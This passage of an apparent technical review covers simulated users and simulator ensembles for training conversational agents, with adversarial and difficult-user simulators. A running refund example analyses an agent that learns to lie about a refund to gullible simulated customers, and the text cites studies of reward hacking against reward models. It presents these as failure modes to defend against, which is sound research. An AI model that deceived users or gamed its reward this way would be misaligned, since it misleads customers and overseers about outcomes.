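Zhu and colleagues call this directive amplification. The model exaggerates the behaviour that a written instruction describes, and the degree of exaggeration depends on the model. The developer therefore no longer knows how widely the simulated customers vary, and an agent may train on customers unlike any real ones.

Removing the directions raised the agent's retail success with all six simulators, from 61.4% to 68.4% on average, but made almost no difference in the airline tasks. Theatrical wording cannot fully explain the rise, because the largest increase, 16.7 points, came with GPT-4o, whose wording had hardly changed. The directions probably also affect what a customer insists on or refuses to reveal.

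A model's habits can also concern judgement rather than style. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real users' next messages with simulated ones in real conversations where an assistant had challenged or endorsed the user's position. People pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, while a GPT-based simulator pushed back after 27.1% of each. The simulator reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. After a challenge, it disputed the assistant's position 21% of the time when that position was judged correct and 49% when it was judged wrong, compared with 19% and 24% for people. An agent trained with such a simulator may learn to guess and wait for correction, because the simulator corrects its errors more often than real customers would.

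Defenders of personas reply that badly written prompts cause these faults. Zhu and colleagues also propose a remedy. They extracted 7,275 user profiles from real chats with an assistant. Each profile pairs commands such as "use 'hmm' to indicate hesitation" with examples from that user's messages, which show how strong the habit should be. On 600 conversations, a GPT-4o judge rated simulated users as matching the real ones in 24.2% of comparisons without profiles and 45.3% with them. Of the five traits compared, technical knowledge matched about 93% of the time with or without profiles. The average for the other four rose from about 7% to 33%, a large improvement, though two thirds of those comparisons still did not match.

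Persona Policies handles amplification better because its search scores what the simulator typed rather than what the prompt requested. In one retail comparison, people averaged 9.2 words per turn, the persona-driven simulator 11.4 and the default simulator 54.6. The persona-driven simulator also expressed emotion at close to the human rate. When restarted from purely cooperative traits, the search still found personas that pushed back and withheld information, so the friction did not simply come from the initial list of traits.

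The robotics argument that simulated users need not be realistic also supports using odd personas, but it does not justify a habit that all the personas share. Huang found that adding examples of real users' reactions to the prompt did not correct the GPT-based simulator. Changing the model did help, as another GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude responded much more like people.

Personas also share some limits that don't come from the model's character. The simulated customer in the refund example has no bank account to check, so a sceptical persona will doubt a true claim from the agent as readily as a false one unless the program gives it a record of what happened to the money.

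### Counting behaviours, not personas

Using many personas may add very little variety. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, ten personas from a single prompt scored 0.000 for coverage on general conversations with an assistant, no better than the default simulator's 0.002. Even the improved persona program sometimes gave different personas the same behaviour. For the jacket exchange, it proposed a meticulous legal clerk and a hurried software engineer. Both had settings that meant giving all the details at once, but it then wrote instructions for both to withhold their email address.

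A persona's settings are also a poor measure of how much its behaviour varies. In *From Business Metrics to Behavioral Personas*, Zhang, Ling and colleagues built simulated sellers with seven adjustable personality traits. They found large effects for 41% of the pairs of traits and measured behaviours, but the responses were often non-linear, so doubling a persona's impatience setting may change its messages a great deal or not at all.

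Variation in a simulated user matters for training when it requires the agent to act differently. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) usefully separates three kinds of variation. The surface form of messages, such as length and typing errors, tests whether the agent understands language. The user's emotions and knowledge test whether the agent adapts. The user's acts test the agent's strategy for the conversation. Lowercase letters and typos make a simulator look human, but a modern language model reads them easily, so they rarely require a different reply.

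Developers could count the acts directly. *Intent Speaks Louder* (2026) distinguishes users who start a new goal, amend the current one, correct the agent's mistake, supply information or accept what the agent offers. If a fraction p_k of simulated replies at the same point in a conversation perform act k, a standard measure of diversity gives the effective number of acts:

N = exp(−Σ_k p_k ln p_k)

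N is 1 if all ten personas supply the order number on request, even if their spelling differs, and 2 if five supply it and five correct the agent instead. A high N is not necessarily good, because real users may do only one thing at that point, so the proportions need to be compared with those of real users.

Simulated users can also differ from real ones in when they reveal what they want. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that real users reveal 56% of their goal in the first turn on average, while assistant models prompted to act as users reveal much more. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a user who asked for a female voice for a voice assistant, accepted a Colombian one, ran into problems with it and only then requested a Mexican one. The simulated user requested the Mexican voice straight away. An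 agent trained with that simulated user would get no practice in undoing a decision.

Totals over a conversation can still mislead, because exploitation depends on how the user reacts to what the agent does. Persona Policies computes its 19 numbers from the customer's messages alone. A simulator that rejects only the agent's false statements discourages lying, but it could score the same as one that rejects statements equally often at random, which does not. The classifier's reliance on style adds to the problem. For one retail simulator, three measures of message length accounted for about two thirds of the weight in the classifier's decisions. On the general conversations, the improved personas matched people's human-likeness score almost exactly (0.990 against 0.989), but their clarification behaviour was slightly less like people's than the default simulator's.

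Huang's comparison avoids this weakness because it measures a reaction. It takes the difference in pushback after challenges and endorsements for the simulator, and subtracts the same difference for people:

D = (27.1% − 27.1%) − (20.5% − 8.2%) = −12.3 percentage points

A value of zero would mean that the assistant's stance affects the simulator's pushback as much as it affects people's. Developers could test a set of personas for a suspected exploit in the same way. In the refund example, they would replay one conversation to every persona, once with a true claim of success and once with a false one. As before, honesty earns the most reward only if fewer than half of the personas accept the false claim. The personas must also keep accepting the true claim, or the agent will learn that telling the truth is not rewarded either.

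## Training against several separate simulators

Changing a simulator's persona does not remove the underlying model's habits, so another defence is to vary the model as well. A simulator ensemble is a set of separately built simulators used together in training. They may run on different language models, or one may follow written rules while another imitates recorded conversations. If the simulators have different flaws, training will reward an exploit only if it works on most or all of them.

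### Three ways to combine simulators

Let J_k(π) be the average reward that policy π earns with simulator k, out of K simulators. The simplest rule picks a simulator at random for each conversation, which maximises the average, as domain randomisation does:

J_avg(π) = (1/K) Σ_k J_k(π)

The strictest rule counts only the simulator with which the agent does worst:

J_min(π) = min_k J_k(π)

An adaptive rule picks simulator k with a probability p_k that changes during training, usually in favour of simulators with which the agent does badly:

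J_ada(π) = Σ_k p_k J_k(π)

In the refund example, suppose each of five simulators has an independent 30% chance of being gullible. Under the average rule, the chance that lying is advantageous is about 16%, the same as with five randomly drawn customers. Under the worst-member rule, the chance is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, because all five must be gullible. A single sound simulator lowers the lie's worst-member score to 0.2.

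The worst-member rule has drawbacks that these figures don't show. Suppose one simulator is broken and ends almost every conversation early, so that every policy earns 0.1 with it. Honesty and the lie then both have a worst-member score of 0.1, and the other four simulators no longer influence training. The rule also requires many more conversations, because each conversation has only one user and the developer must run separate ones with every simulator to find out which is currently the worst.

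### How shared flaws and long searches weaken the protection

If the five simulators share the flaw, so that either all or none of them are gullible, the chance that lying is rewarded is again 30% under both rules.

Reinforcement learning also tries many kinds of behaviour, and one successful exploit is enough. Suppose there are 100 possible exploits, each of which independently has a 30% chance of working on each simulator. The chance that at least one beats the worst-member rule is

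1 − (1 − 0.3⁵)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 22%

Under the average rule, some exploit is almost certain to be rewarded. A few more simulators can restore the protection if they are independent of one another. With eight instead of five, the 22% falls to 0.7%, because each new simulator removes 70% of the exploits that worked on all the others.

A little sharing undoes most of this. Suppose that each exploit has a 10% chance of being a shared case, in which it works on all the simulators or on none, and is otherwise independent. The chance that a given exploit works on all five rises from 0.24% to

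0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 3.2%

With 100 possible exploits, the chance that at least one beats the worst-member rule is now 96%, and adding simulators cannot lower it below 95%. An ensemble's value therefore depends much more on how rarely its members fail together than on how many it has.

### MUST, an ensemble tested with people

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *One Cannot Stand for Everyone!*, tested their simulator-ensemble framework, MUST (Multiple User Simulators), on restaurant search and booking. The task comes from MultiWOZ, a collection of written conversations in which people play both the customer and the booking assistant. The agent was much simpler than a current language model. A small network chose among nine acts, such as presenting a result or asking for booking details, and templates supplied the words. The agent's reward was +1 for success and −1 for failure, minus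 0.1 for each additional turn.

Liu and colleagues used seven simulators. Three follow the same written rules about what to say next but word it differently, using templates, stored sentences or a text-generating network. Three others use recurrent neural networks, an older type of language model. They built the seventh by fine-tuning a small GPT model, first on conversations produced by the rule-based simulators and then on MultiWOZ. They trained with four simulators and held out the other three for testing.

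Training took 100,000 steps. For the first 40,000, the program picked simulators uniformly at random. After that, it paused every 2,000 steps, tested the agent in 200 conversations with each simulator and updated the probabilities. The rule adapts a method for multi-armed bandits, problems in which a gambler must choose among slot machines with unknown payouts:

x̂_j = x̄_j + √(2 ln t / T_j)

z_j = 1 / (x̂_j − τ min_i x̄_i)

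p_j = z_j / Σ_i z_i

Here x̄_j is the agent's success rate with simulator j, T_j is how often the program has picked that simulator, t is the number of steps so far and τ is 0.75. A high success rate gives a small z_j, so the program picks that simulator less often. The square-root term normally makes a bandit method more likely to try options it has rarely picked. Here the term is in a denominator, so it slightly lowers the probability of picking such a simulator. It still makes the probabilities more equal overall, because it adds a similar amount to every denominator.

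Suppose that in the refund example three of the five simulators are gullible, the square-root term is about 0.05 for each, and rewards are used as success rates. An agent that always lies scores 1.0 with the gullible simulators and 0.2 with the sound ones, so the program sends only 14% of conversations to the gullible ones. Lying then earns 0.31 on average, well below the 0.6 for honesty. But if the agent is always honest, all five success rates are equal, so the program picks uniformly and lying would again earn 0.68. Under this rule, the two effects balance when the agent lies in about 12% of conversations, compared with all of them under the average rule and none under the worst-member rule.

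The main results, as percentages of successful conversations, were:

| Simulators in training | Success with those simulators | Success with three unseen simulators | Success with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with templates | 97.5 | 80.7 | 76 |
| Rules with stored sentences | 90.0 | 92.3 | 84 |
| Recurrent network with templates | 99.0 | 72.3 | 34 |
| Fine-tuned GPT | 82.0 | 81.8 | 58 |
| All four, picked uniformly | 91.6 | 93.4 | 92 |
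| All four, picked adaptively | 91.6 | 94.7 | 92 |

The agent with the highest score in training did worst with people. Training started from a randomly initialised agent, which presumably almost never succeeded. If so, about 34% of the gain from training carried over to people for the agent trained with the recurrent network, and about 100% for the agents trained with either ensemble.

The human test had only five unpaid volunteers, who each pursued ten goals with every agent. The ensembles' lead over the best single simulator, 46 successes out of 50 against 42, could be chance. Their lead over the average single simulator, 92% against 63%, is much less likely to be. Much of the benefit of an ensemble may be that developers don't have to choose one simulator, since they rarely know in advance which will turn out best.

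The simulators held out for testing closely resembled those used in training. One follows the same written rules as two of the training simulators, and the others are recurrent networks like a third. When Liu and colleagues removed the stored-sentence simulator from the ensemble and tested the agent on it, the agent succeeded only 55% of the time, compared with 54% for an agent trained on the template simulator alone. The template and stored-sentence simulators follow the same rules, so the difference in wording was apparently enough to make the agent fail often, and adding two simulators of other kinds to the training did not help. On the unseen simulator with generated wording, the agent trained on the same three-member ensemble with uniform picking succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the best agent trained on a single member.

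Training with one simulator after another made the agent forget the earlier ones. Its success with the stored-sentence simulator fell from 93.0% to 59.5% after training with the recurrent network, and to 47.5% after the GPT model. An agent trained with a single new simulator, built from the merged conversations of several sources, succeeded with people 90% of the time, about as often as agents trained with the ensembles. Choosing simulators adaptively rather than uniformly mainly sped up training.

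### Combining language models to cover more behaviour

Current simulators are mostly language models. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) examined whether combining them represents real users better. The researchers took 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing from WildChat, a public collection of chats with an assistant. They gave the goals of those conversations to 24 simulators, each of which pursued them with the same assistant.

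A language model then described the user's behaviour in each conversation, including how the user made requests, gave background and reacted to answers. The program converted the descriptions into vectors and grouped them into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. If P is the proportion of real conversations in each cluster and Q the proportion of simulated ones, the gap between them is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

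JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

and KL(P ‖ M) = Σ_c P(c) log[P(c)/M(c)]. The divergence is 0 if the simulator produces every kind of behaviour as often as people do. Two matched sets of real conversations scored 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing, so those values are a realistic floor.

To combine two simulators, the program picked one at random for each conversation. The closest single simulators were Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.246 on coding and 0.466 on writing, and GPT-5.4, which scored 0.248 and 0.479. Combining them lowered the scores to 0.226 and 0.459. That closed about 9% of the gap between Gemini's score and the floor on coding, and under 2% on writing.

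Mixing two distributions cannot give a larger divergence than the average of their separate divergences, so a pair is worth using only if it beats its better member. Only four of the eleven pairs did so on both tasks. Gemma 4 31B's divergence on coding rose from 0.297 alone to 0.346 when it was paired with Claude Haiku 4.5, whose behaviour is similar but further from people's. Pairing helps if the second simulator adds behaviour that the first lacks without adding too much that people never do.

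These figures measure coverage of user behaviour. Mehri and colleagues trained no agent, so it is unknown whether a smaller gap would have made an agent better with people. A mixture that covers more kinds of behaviour could still contain two equally gullible customers. Even if only one were gullible, the false refund claim would average 0.6, the same as honesty, and training would not favour either.

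### Varied partners in a cooking game

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger test with people. It used a simplified version of Overcooked, a cooperative video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and try to deliver as many soups as possible. An agent that has practised only with copies of itself learns one routine, such as always walking clockwise, and gets in the way of a partner who does something else.

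Fictitious Co-Play first trains 32 agents separately, each with copies of itself and from a different random starting point. It saves three versions of each agent: one before training, one at half its final score and one after training. A new agent then trains with all 96 versions. These no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

In the human study, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute rounds with agents trained in different ways. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with agents trained by self-play, in a population that learned together, or alongside a model that imitated human players. Participants also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent as a partner.

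For builders of simulators, the most useful result is that variety in the partners' skill mattered more than the number of partners. Strouse and colleagues' full method, which trained an agent with 32 partners at three levels of skill, averaged 10.6 deliveries when the agent played with an imitation of a human player. With only four partners at the same three levels, the average was 8.4. With all 32 partners but no beginners or half-trained players, it fell to 4.7, and this experts-only version also did significantly worse with people. Experts that differ only in their random starting points are apparently too alike, and the same may be true of a set of language models that are all helpful and articulate.

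The game's program counts the soups, so no partner can be talked into reporting more, as a gullible customer could be. The study shows that varied partners help with situations missing from training, but it doesn't test whether they prevent false rewards.

Even with several training partners, agents failed when all the partners shared a flaw. In one kitchen, onion soup is quicker to make than tomato soup, so partners trained to maximise the score all make onion soup. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows that when a person dislikes onions and starts on tomato soup, the Fictitious Co-Play agent spoils the person's plan. More partners trained for the same score would not have helped. The paper argues that the set of partners should also include some with other preferences, even ones that lower the score.

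Developers can also make the partners differ on purpose instead of relying on random starting points. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trains new partners to cooperate badly with earlier ones, so that they must find another way to play. In the paper's own Overcooked study, the agent trained with these partners scored above 3.25, the average people achieved with an expert human partner, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.045).

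### Errors that survive averaging over reward models

Ensembles have a longer record as a defence against the exploitation of reward models, which are networks that learn from people's choices between replies to predict which reply they would prefer. Training against a reward model can raise the scores it gives while the replies get worse, much as an agent can exploit a simulated user.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds. A much larger reward model stood in for people's true preferences. They compared the average and worst-member rules with one that subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

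R = mean(R_k) − λ · variance(R_k)

They first used each rule to pick the best of up to 12,500 replies. With a quarter of the training labels deliberately wrong, averaging eventually picked worse replies as the number of candidates grew, while the worst-member and penalty rules did not. In reinforcement learning, both of these rules reduced the problem, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model eliminated it. With a single reward model, eliminating the problem took a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

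Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used preferences from people and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each into five reward models. Ensembles of models with different pretraining seeds did better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than a single model. But some errors appeared in every member. Summarisers trained for quality became too wordy, those trained for factual accuracy became too brief, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the worst-member rule did worse than the other rules, contrary to what Coste and colleagues' experiments would suggest. The best rule therefore seems to depend on the setting.

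Those experiments used small models that are now several generations old, and all the reward models in each ensemble learned from the same preference data. But exploitation has also occurred with models from different developers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems, with a reward averaged over evaluators from four families: Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. One of the evaluators was the model being trained, which may have made the reward easier to exploit, and the experiment used the average, which is the weakest of the rules for combining scores.

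*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains from training carry over to the true reward if the ensemble's average reward is close enough to it. Averaging brings the two closer by cancelling errors that differ between members, but errors that all members share remain.

### Are different language models independent?

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a way to express how much an ensemble is worth. They study models that score replies, but a simulator's average reward for a policy can play the same part. If J members have errors of equal size and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their mean is as large as that of

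J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent members. With ρ = 0.3, five simulators are worth 2.3 independent ones and 24 are worth three. No number of them is worth more than 1/ρ, or about 3.3.

They also examine what happens when a search picks the best-scoring of n candidates. The amount by which the winner's score overstates its quality is, on average, at most

√(2σ² ln n / J_eff)

where σ² is the variance of one member's error. (This leaves out any constant error for the whole task, which doesn't affect which candidate wins.) Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 doubles ln n, so J_eff must double to keep the limit where it was. Five simulators with a correlation of 0.3 would need to become worth 4.5 independent ones, which is more than any number of such simulators can be worth. The formula assumes that large errors are rare, and a flaw that an agent can trigger at will may break that assumption.

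Nobody has measured ρ for the simulator flaws that matter in training, but there are reasons to expect it to be well above zero. The models learn from overlapping web text, and developers then train most of them to be helpful assistants. In the study by Mehri and colleagues, 30% of the comparisons between two simulators gave a divergence below 0.10, and the most similar pairs usually came from the same family. Even the best simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a divergence of 0.246 from real users on coding, so many simulators are much closer to one another than to people.

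However, the unrealistic pushback that Huang found in one GPT-based simulator was much less of a problem with other models, so at least that flaw was not common to all of them. An ensemble can also be useful without complete independence, since five simulators with a correlation of 0.3 are still worth more than twice as much as one.

How a simulator was built may matter more than which company made the model. In Mehri and colleagues' comparison, UserLM-8B, a fine-tuned simulator, differed most from the rest. Separate simulators built by the same method can share the same error. *High-Quality Diversification for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), for example, used an ensemble of user models that started from different random values but were all trained to imitate the same expert simulator. If that expert is easy to deceive, the models that imitate it probably will be too.

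Agreement between simulators is no evidence that they are right. Afrin and Shihab prove this for scoring models. If an error shared by every model in an ensemble were instead part of the true quality, the models' scores and the disagreements between them would be the same, so nothing inside the ensemble can distinguish the two cases. Similarly, five simulated customers who all thank the agent for a refund that never happened look exactly like five who received one. Telling them apart requires outside information, such as the bank record or a real customer.

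With such a record, a developer could at least measure how often the simulators fail together, by presenting many different false claims to all five and counting the claims that all of them accept. If each simulator accepts 30% of the claims and their errors are independent, all five will accept about one claim in 400. If all five accept one in 30 instead, the ensemble gives far less protection than its size suggests. Pairwise correlations cannot replace this count, because ensembles can share them and still differ in how often all their members fail at once. The count covers only the kinds of false claim that the developer thought to include, and the agent could find others.

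## Simulators that look for the agent's failures

A developer can check only for weaknesses that somebody has thought of, and random variation finds the others slowly. Suppose an agent fails only when a customer has two orders, changes their mind, and does so after agreeing to pay. If each of these happens independently in 5% of simulated conversations, all three coincide about once in 8,000. An adversarial simulator, which uses training or search to find ways to make the agent fail, can reach such a combination sooner because it repeats and refines whatever has already caused trouble.

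*Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation* (2020) compares random and trained opposition on a task in which one robot arm tries to pick up a block while another gets in its way. An ordinary agent's success rate fell by about 30% more when a trained adversary controlled the second arm than when that arm moved at random. If the block started near the adversary's arm, the adversary pushed it off the table.

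### A game between two learners

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) starts from the idea that an error in a simulator acts like an extra force. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the robot moves as though something were holding its foot back. An agent that copes with well-chosen pushes should therefore also cope with a wrong friction value, without anyone having to list every setting that might be wrong.

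Let J(π, ν) be the agent's average reward when it follows policy π and the adversary follows policy ν. The adversary's reward is −J, so the two players want opposite things, and training looks for

max_π min_ν J(π, ν)

This resembles the worst-member rule for ensembles, except that the adversary can learn new behaviour rather than being limited to a fixed list of simulators.

Solving the game exactly would take far too long, so the program trains the agent and the adversary in turn. It first freezes the adversary, runs a batch of attempts and updates the agent to earn more reward. After several such updates, it freezes the agent and updates the adversary to reduce the agent's reward. It repeats the two phases for a fixed number of rounds, 500 for most of the tasks. Both sides have to keep learning, because an agent that trains against a fixed adversary can adapt to that adversary's particular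 behaviour.

In the refund example, this game removes the exploit. If the adversary can choose whether the customer believes the false claim, it earns more by making the customer disbelieve it whenever the agent lies at all. An agent that lies with probability p then earns 0.6 − 0.4p, which is highest at p = 0. The adversary has the same incentive against any exploit that depends on the user. But it must be able to simulate a customer who doubts the agent, and a model that always accepts the agent's claims may never do so.

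Pinto and colleagues tested the method on five simulated bodies, including a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper, and trained 50 policies per task from different starting points. The adversary could push only at chosen places, such as the hopper's foot. When they tested the best policies without an adversary, the walker scored 5,854 after adversarial training and 5,418 after ordinary training. The running "half-cheetah" scored 5,444 against 5,093, and scores on the other three tasks were about equal. The adversarially trained policies also kept more of their reward when the testers changed the robot's mass or the floor's friction, although the adversary had only pushed, which supports the analogy between errors and forces. However, all the tests used the same physics engine, so they provide little evidence about real robots.

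### The customer nobody could serve

Pinto and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary with enough power can make every task impossible. In conversation this takes very little power, since a simulated customer can defeat every agent by never giving an order number or by hanging up after the greeting. If all eight attempts in a GRPO update fail, each reward equals the group average, so no reply becomes more or less probable and the agent learns nothing, even though the adversary earns the maximum reward.

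In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated hopper against an adversary, raising the adversary's strength from 10% to 100% of the agent's own over 300 rounds. Once the adversary reached full strength, the agent's reward fell to zero and stayed there. The adversary can also learn faster than the agent, which *Taming the Adversary* (2026) gives as one reason this kind of training is often unstable.

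The simplest remedy is to limit what the adversary can do, as Pinto and colleagues did by capping its force. *LiRA* (2024) adjusts the limit automatically. In about 80 minutes of training on a real walking robot, it kept the disturbance weak for the first half and strengthened it later. Limits are harder to set for a simulated customer, because rudeness and forgetfulness can't be measured in the same unit. Even forgetting a single detail may be harmless or make the task fail, depending on the detail.

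### Rewarding regret instead of failure

Dennis and colleagues changed the adversary's reward. Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent, which attempts the same tasks as the first. The adversary's reward is the difference between their scores:

regret = J(second agent) − J(first agent)

If a task is impossible, both agents score zero and so does the adversary. The adversary earns most from tasks that the second agent can do but the first cannot yet.

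In each round, the adversary builds an environment and both agents attempt it several times. The program estimates regret as the second agent's best score minus the first agent's average score. It updates the adversary and the second agent to increase regret, and the first agent to reduce it. If quick solutions earn a bonus, the adversary scores highest by building the easiest task that the first agent still fails, because the second agent finishes it soonest. Difficulty therefore rises as the first agent improves.

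They tried this on a grid, where the adversary placed the start, the goal and the obstacles. They then tested the agents on mazes that a person had designed and that none of the agents had seen:

| Training | Success in the "Labyrinth" | Success in the "Maze" |
|---|---|---|
| Random obstacles | 0% | 0% |
| Adversary rewarded for failure | 10% | 0% |
| Adversary rewarded for regret | 40% | 18% |

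Each figure comes from only 50 attempts, ten for each of five training runs. Still, random placement rarely produces long corridors, and the adversary rewarded for the agent's failure was not rewarded for leaving a route to the goal.

A simulated customer who reveals the order number only when asked would suit PAIRED well, because an agent can succeed by asking but fails if it guesses. But regret is a poor training target when the reward itself is false, because a missed chance to deceive the customer counts as regret. With a gullible customer in the refund example, the best possible reward is 1.0, from lying, and an agent that lies with probability p falls short of it by 0.4(1 − p). With a sound customer, the best possible reward is 0.6 and the shortfall is 0.4p. If the agent cannot tell the two customers apart, the larger of the two shortfalls is smallest at p = 0.5. Training for the lowest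 worst-case regret would therefore produce an agent that lies half the time, whereas the original game makes it honest.

Dennis and colleagues prove that minimising regret chooses a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, if such a policy exists. The proof requires the differences among successful outcomes to be smaller than the gap between success and failure. The refund example breaks this condition, because a successful lie beats honesty by 0.4, exactly as much as honesty beats a failed lie. Minimising regret is safer when the agent cannot change the reward through persuasion, such as when the reward comes from a database.

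### Making trouble without changing the request

Another remedy is to let the adversary control how the customer behaves but not what the customer wants. StressSim, presented in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026), splits the simulated customer into three parts. A tracker lists the customer's goals and records which ones the agent has met. A planner chooses the customer's next action, and a writer turns the plan into a message. The adversary can change only the planner's instructions.

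A conversation counts as valid if the customer states or confirms every detail that the agent needs. The customer must also sound natural, stay consistent, avoid excessive repetition, let the conversation progress and genuinely pursue the goal. Language models judge all of this. The adversary's score for one conversation is then

R = −(share of subtasks the agent completed) − β(1 − C)

where C is 1 for a valid conversation and 0 for an invalid one, and β is 5. A valid conversation scores between −1 and 0, while an invalid one scores −5 at best. Withholding the order number for good would make the agent fail but would cost the adversary far more than it gained.

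The search starts again for every task. A language model reads the most successful instructions so far, with extracts from the conversations they produced, and proposes changes, such as revealing a requirement later. The program tries the new versions on the agent and keeps the best. The search uses 20 conversations per task and trains no model. The most common tactic it found, holding back a detail or a fallback option until a certain stage, appeared in 48% of the final instructions for MultiWOZ and 34% of those for τ-bench.

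The validity rules are only as reliable as the judge that applies them. Two people checked 100 of its decisions, and their chance-corrected agreement with the judge on overall validity was 0.68 and 0.84, where 1 is perfect. Agreement was weaker on whether the customer had supplied all the necessary details (0.34 and 0.74), mostly because the judge rejected conversations that the people accepted, which is a safer error than accepting invalid ones. Meeting the rules also shows only that a customer could behave this way, not how many do.

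### What difficult users reveal in tests

Most work on difficult simulated users tests agents rather than training them. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) wrote four kinds of difficult behaviour by hand, based on marketing research and real chats. Some users ask for services the agent cannot provide, such as a window seat when the booking tool has no seat option. Others chat about unrelated things and complain if the agent ignores them. Impatient users may get angry after a failure or delay, are more likely to do so each time, and stay cynical afterwards. The fourth kind send fragments, such as "Book train, 2", or messages cut off in the middle. A tracker ensures that all of them eventually supply what the task requires.

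Unrelated chat lowered success the most, by an average of 29.1% relative to cooperative users across five models and two benchmarks. The effect varied greatly between models. On MultiWOZ, chatty users lowered GPT-4.1-mini's success only from 92.7% to 89.3%, but they lowered Qwen3-235B's from 77.8% to 57.3%. Impatient users made every model apologise much more often. The apologies could make users angrier, and they used up steps needed for the task, since each conversation was limited to 30. An agent trained to be robust to impatient users would have to learn to stop apologising and continue with the booking.

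He, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents*, control the traits more precisely. They find directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to traits such as impatience, incoherence and scepticism, then shift the simulated user's activations along them by a chosen amount. This needs no further training and doesn't rely on the model's interpretation of a written instruction. On an extended version of τ-bench, leading models' performance fell by 4% to 20% on average. That range covers several traits, including impatience.

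*ECom-Bench* (2025), a test of online customer support, varied three traits of its simulated customers. GPT-4o succeeded 58.3% of the time when customers were calm, patient and clear. Anger alone lowered this to 55.0%, impatience to 48.1% and vagueness to 45.0%, and all three together lowered it to 40.0%. The experiment used just 20 tasks, chosen because personas affected them strongly, so the drops probably overstate the effect on ordinary tasks. The ordering still suggests that vagueness makes a customer harder to help than anger does.

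Sharma and colleagues compared their search with four hand-written behaviours based on those of Shim and colleagues. Their main measure was the chance that an agent would succeed in all four attempts at a task. On τ-bench's retail tasks, the search lowered this chance from 0.320 to 0.100 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 0.296 to 0.112 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The most damaging hand-written behaviour lowered it to 0.144 for Gemini. The chance of succeeding in a single attempt fell less steeply, from 0.588 to 0.384 for Gemini and from 0.480 to 0.332 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

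On MultiWOZ, however, the hand-written users who request unavailable services hurt all three agents more than the search did. With Gemini, they lowered the four-attempt measure to 0.160, while the search lowered it only to 0.620. The paper points out that these users failed the validity check more often, but with Gemini they passed it 98% of the time. The likelier reason is that the search is not allowed to add requests to the customer's goal, as these users do when they ask for unavailable services. This restriction makes the adversary fairer but prevents it from testing some real difficulties.

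The search results also depend on the agent. Instructions that had defeated Gemini 3.8 Flash had no measurable effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.304 with them and 0.296 with the standard user. A fixed collection of difficult customers could become less useful as training changes the agent, and the developer would have to keep repeating the search. Each search takes 20 conversations per task, or 20,000 for a set of 1,000 tasks.

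### Training on a mixture of easy and difficult conversations

Shim and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to imitate successful conversations. After training only on conversations with cooperative users, the model succeeded 91.6% of the time with cooperative users but 61.2% with users who requested unavailable services. Training data with equal shares of the four difficult behaviours raised these figures to 93.5% and 85.7%. Increasing the share of fragmentary messages then raised success with those from 78.4% to 82.3%, but slightly lowered success with every other difficult behaviour except unavailable services. Because the model learned by imitating good examples, the experiment does not show what an agent would learn by pursuing reward.

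*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents NoisyAgent, which uses reinforcement learning. Its simulated users may be ambiguous, contradict themselves or add irrelevant details, and its software tools may fail or return incomplete, misleading or cluttered results. The user's underlying task stays the same. The agent makes 64 attempts at each task, and at most half of them contain such noise.

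The program calculates advantages separately for clean and noisy attempts, so it compares each attempt only with others made under similar conditions. This solves much of the problem that arises when attempts at the same task have different personas.

Training begins with clean conversations only. The program tracks the gap

Δ = success rate in clean attempts − success rate in noisy attempts

and when Δ for a type of noise falls below 0.05, it makes that noise more severe and more frequent. This works like the automatic widening of ranges in robotics. It has a blind spot, though, because an agent that succeeds in 4% of clean attempts and in no noisy ones also has a gap below 0.05 and would get harder conversations that it cannot handle.

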